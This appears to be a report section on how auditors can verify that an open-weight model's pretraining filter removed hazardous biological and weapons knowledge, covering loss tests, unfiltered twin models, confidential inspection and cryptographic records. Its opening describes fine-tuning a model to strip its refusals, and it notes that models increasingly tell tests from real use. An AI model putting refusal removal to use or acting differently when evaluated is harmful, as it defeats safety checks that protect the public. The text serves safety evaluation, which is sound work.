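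Anyone testing an open-weight model can first train away its refusals. OpenAI did this by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. To test what a filter removed, the tester has to do this without teaching the model the missing subject. OpenAI's full attack also trained gpt-oss on biology data, including questions from WMDP, which is sensible for estimating how dangerous a model could become but would spoil a test of the filter. Web search also raises biology scores, so a tester should turn it off when checking the filter and leave it on when judging whether the model is safe to release.

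A formatting mistake can make a model seem to lack knowledge it has. In Reflection's tests, some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the scoring program would have counted clear answers as missing if Reflection had not corrected for this. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could lead testers to miss a dangerous capability.

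Comparing a model's scores in related subjects is a better indication of filtering than a single score, because a selective filter should weaken pathogen knowledge more than general biology. Beam shows the opposite pattern, ranking eighth of the 13 models in molecular biology, joint third in virology and first on human pathogens. This fits Reflection's statement that it has yet to filter for individual harms, but the evidence is weak because only one percentage point separated the top five models on the pathogen test.

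### Measuring loss on withheld documents

An auditor can avoid the problem of refusals by measuring how well the model predicts hazardous documents, since this doesn't involve asking it for help. The auditor would keep the documents secret and would need the model's weights or the probabilities it gives to each token. The best version to test is the one from before post-training, because post-training can change how a model predicts ordinary text.

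A high loss proves little by itself, because technical papers are hard to predict. The auditor could compare them with similar papers published after the model's knowledge cutoff, which the developer cannot have used. For gpt-oss, the cutoff is June 2024. One possible measure is

familiarity = average loss on papers from after the cutoff − average loss on papers from before it

Suppose a model's average loss on harmless biology papers is 2.20 for those published after the cutoff and 2.10 for those published before it, so their familiarity is 0.10. If the familiarity of hazardous papers is also 0.10, the developer probably trained on many of them. If it is 0.01, the model predicts the old hazardous papers only slightly better than the new ones, as we would expect if the filter had removed the old ones.

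This test can go wrong in several ways. New papers may be harder to predict because scientists have moved on to new topics. A model that was trained on a paper only once may show little sign of it, so the auditor would need a large collection of papers. The model could also have learned the same facts from a textbook or another model's output, which the test wouldn't detect. A developer who knew which papers the auditor had could remove only those.

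### Comparing the model with an unfiltered twin

Comparing a filtered model with a matched unfiltered one provides the best evidence that the filter changed what the model learned. O'Brien and colleagues released both models, along with versions saved after pretraining but before annealing, so other researchers can see how much each stage contributed. The developer of a highly capable model has good reason not to release the unfiltered version, since it would give attackers the capabilities the filter was supposed to prevent. The developer could instead let an auditor test that version privately.

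The twin is also expensive. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $8.4 million at $4 an hour. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needed a little over a tenth as many hours, so its twin would cost about $1 million or less. A developer could reasonably train only the small twin, but the result might not hold for the large model, because the effect of filtering has tended to grow with model size.

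The auditor should also check the training records, because the comparison misleads if the two models differ in anything besides the filter.

### Inspecting the filter and its data

Bengio and colleagues note that developers can give auditors full access to a model before release. The same arrangement could cover the filter. Under a confidentiality agreement, an auditor could read the blocklist, run the classifier, and examine samples of the documents the developer removed and kept. This avoids publishing material that would help an attacker. The auditor should choose the samples, because a developer could pick ones that make the filter look good. The auditor should also plant known hazardous documents to estimate recall.

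An auditor can inspect how the filter treats the documents they see, but this doesn't prove that the developer ran the filter on the whole corpus or trained the released model only on the filtered text. The developer might have added unfiltered text in mid-training or started from another company's unfiltered model.

Statistical tests can help detect whether a model was started from another model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes methods for telling whether two models were trained independently, and checking a single pair takes little computing. But current methods don't work as well on models that merge several others, or on distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs. The auditor would still have to ask the developer which models generated the training data.

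### Cryptographic records

A hash function turns a file into a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Before training, a developer could compute a code for every document, combine the codes in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and continue until only one code remained. It would publish that final code. Later, the developer could prove that a particular document belonged to the corpus by showing the document and one code from each round. For a corpus of 410 million documents, the number of rounds is

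log₂(410,000,000) ≈ 28.6, or 29 rounds

This is very little data, and it stops a developer from secretly cleaning up the corpus after an auditor asks to see it. However, it can't show that the developer trained the model only on that corpus.

Proof-of-training methods aim to let outsiders verify what a model was trained on. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could show that a training run excluded certain data without revealing the data it used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the computing needed for runs with trillions of pieces of data and billions of parameters as prohibitive for now. It predicts that even if these proofs become practical, they will be useful for safety only in niche applications.

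Defining what the developer excluded is also a problem. A proof that the corpus lacks one exact file would not rule out a copy that differs by one comma. A proof that every document scored below the classifier's threshold would be valid even if the classifier had missed thousands of weapons documents. An auditor would therefore still have to test the filter and the model.

For now, the most practical check is probably a confidential inspection before release, combined with knowledge tests on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the developer can afford to train an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, privately comparing the two would make the evidence much stronger.

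### What a useful disclosure contains

A developer can publish all of the following without releasing its blocklist, its classifier or any hazardous documents:

- The subjects it targeted, with biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber content listed separately.
- The data sources and training stages that the filter covered, those it skipped, and any other models that supplied weights or training text.
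- The type of filter, with its estimated recall and false-positive rate and a description of the documents used to measure them.
- The number and share of documents and tokens removed, by subject and stage.
- Scores on the filtered subject and its harmless neighbours, with and without the filter, or a statement that no unfiltered version exists.
- How the testers handled refusals, web search and answer formats.
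- The strongest attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning or by supplying documents, with their cost and results.
- Who checked the claims from outside the company, what they could examine, and what the developer withheld.
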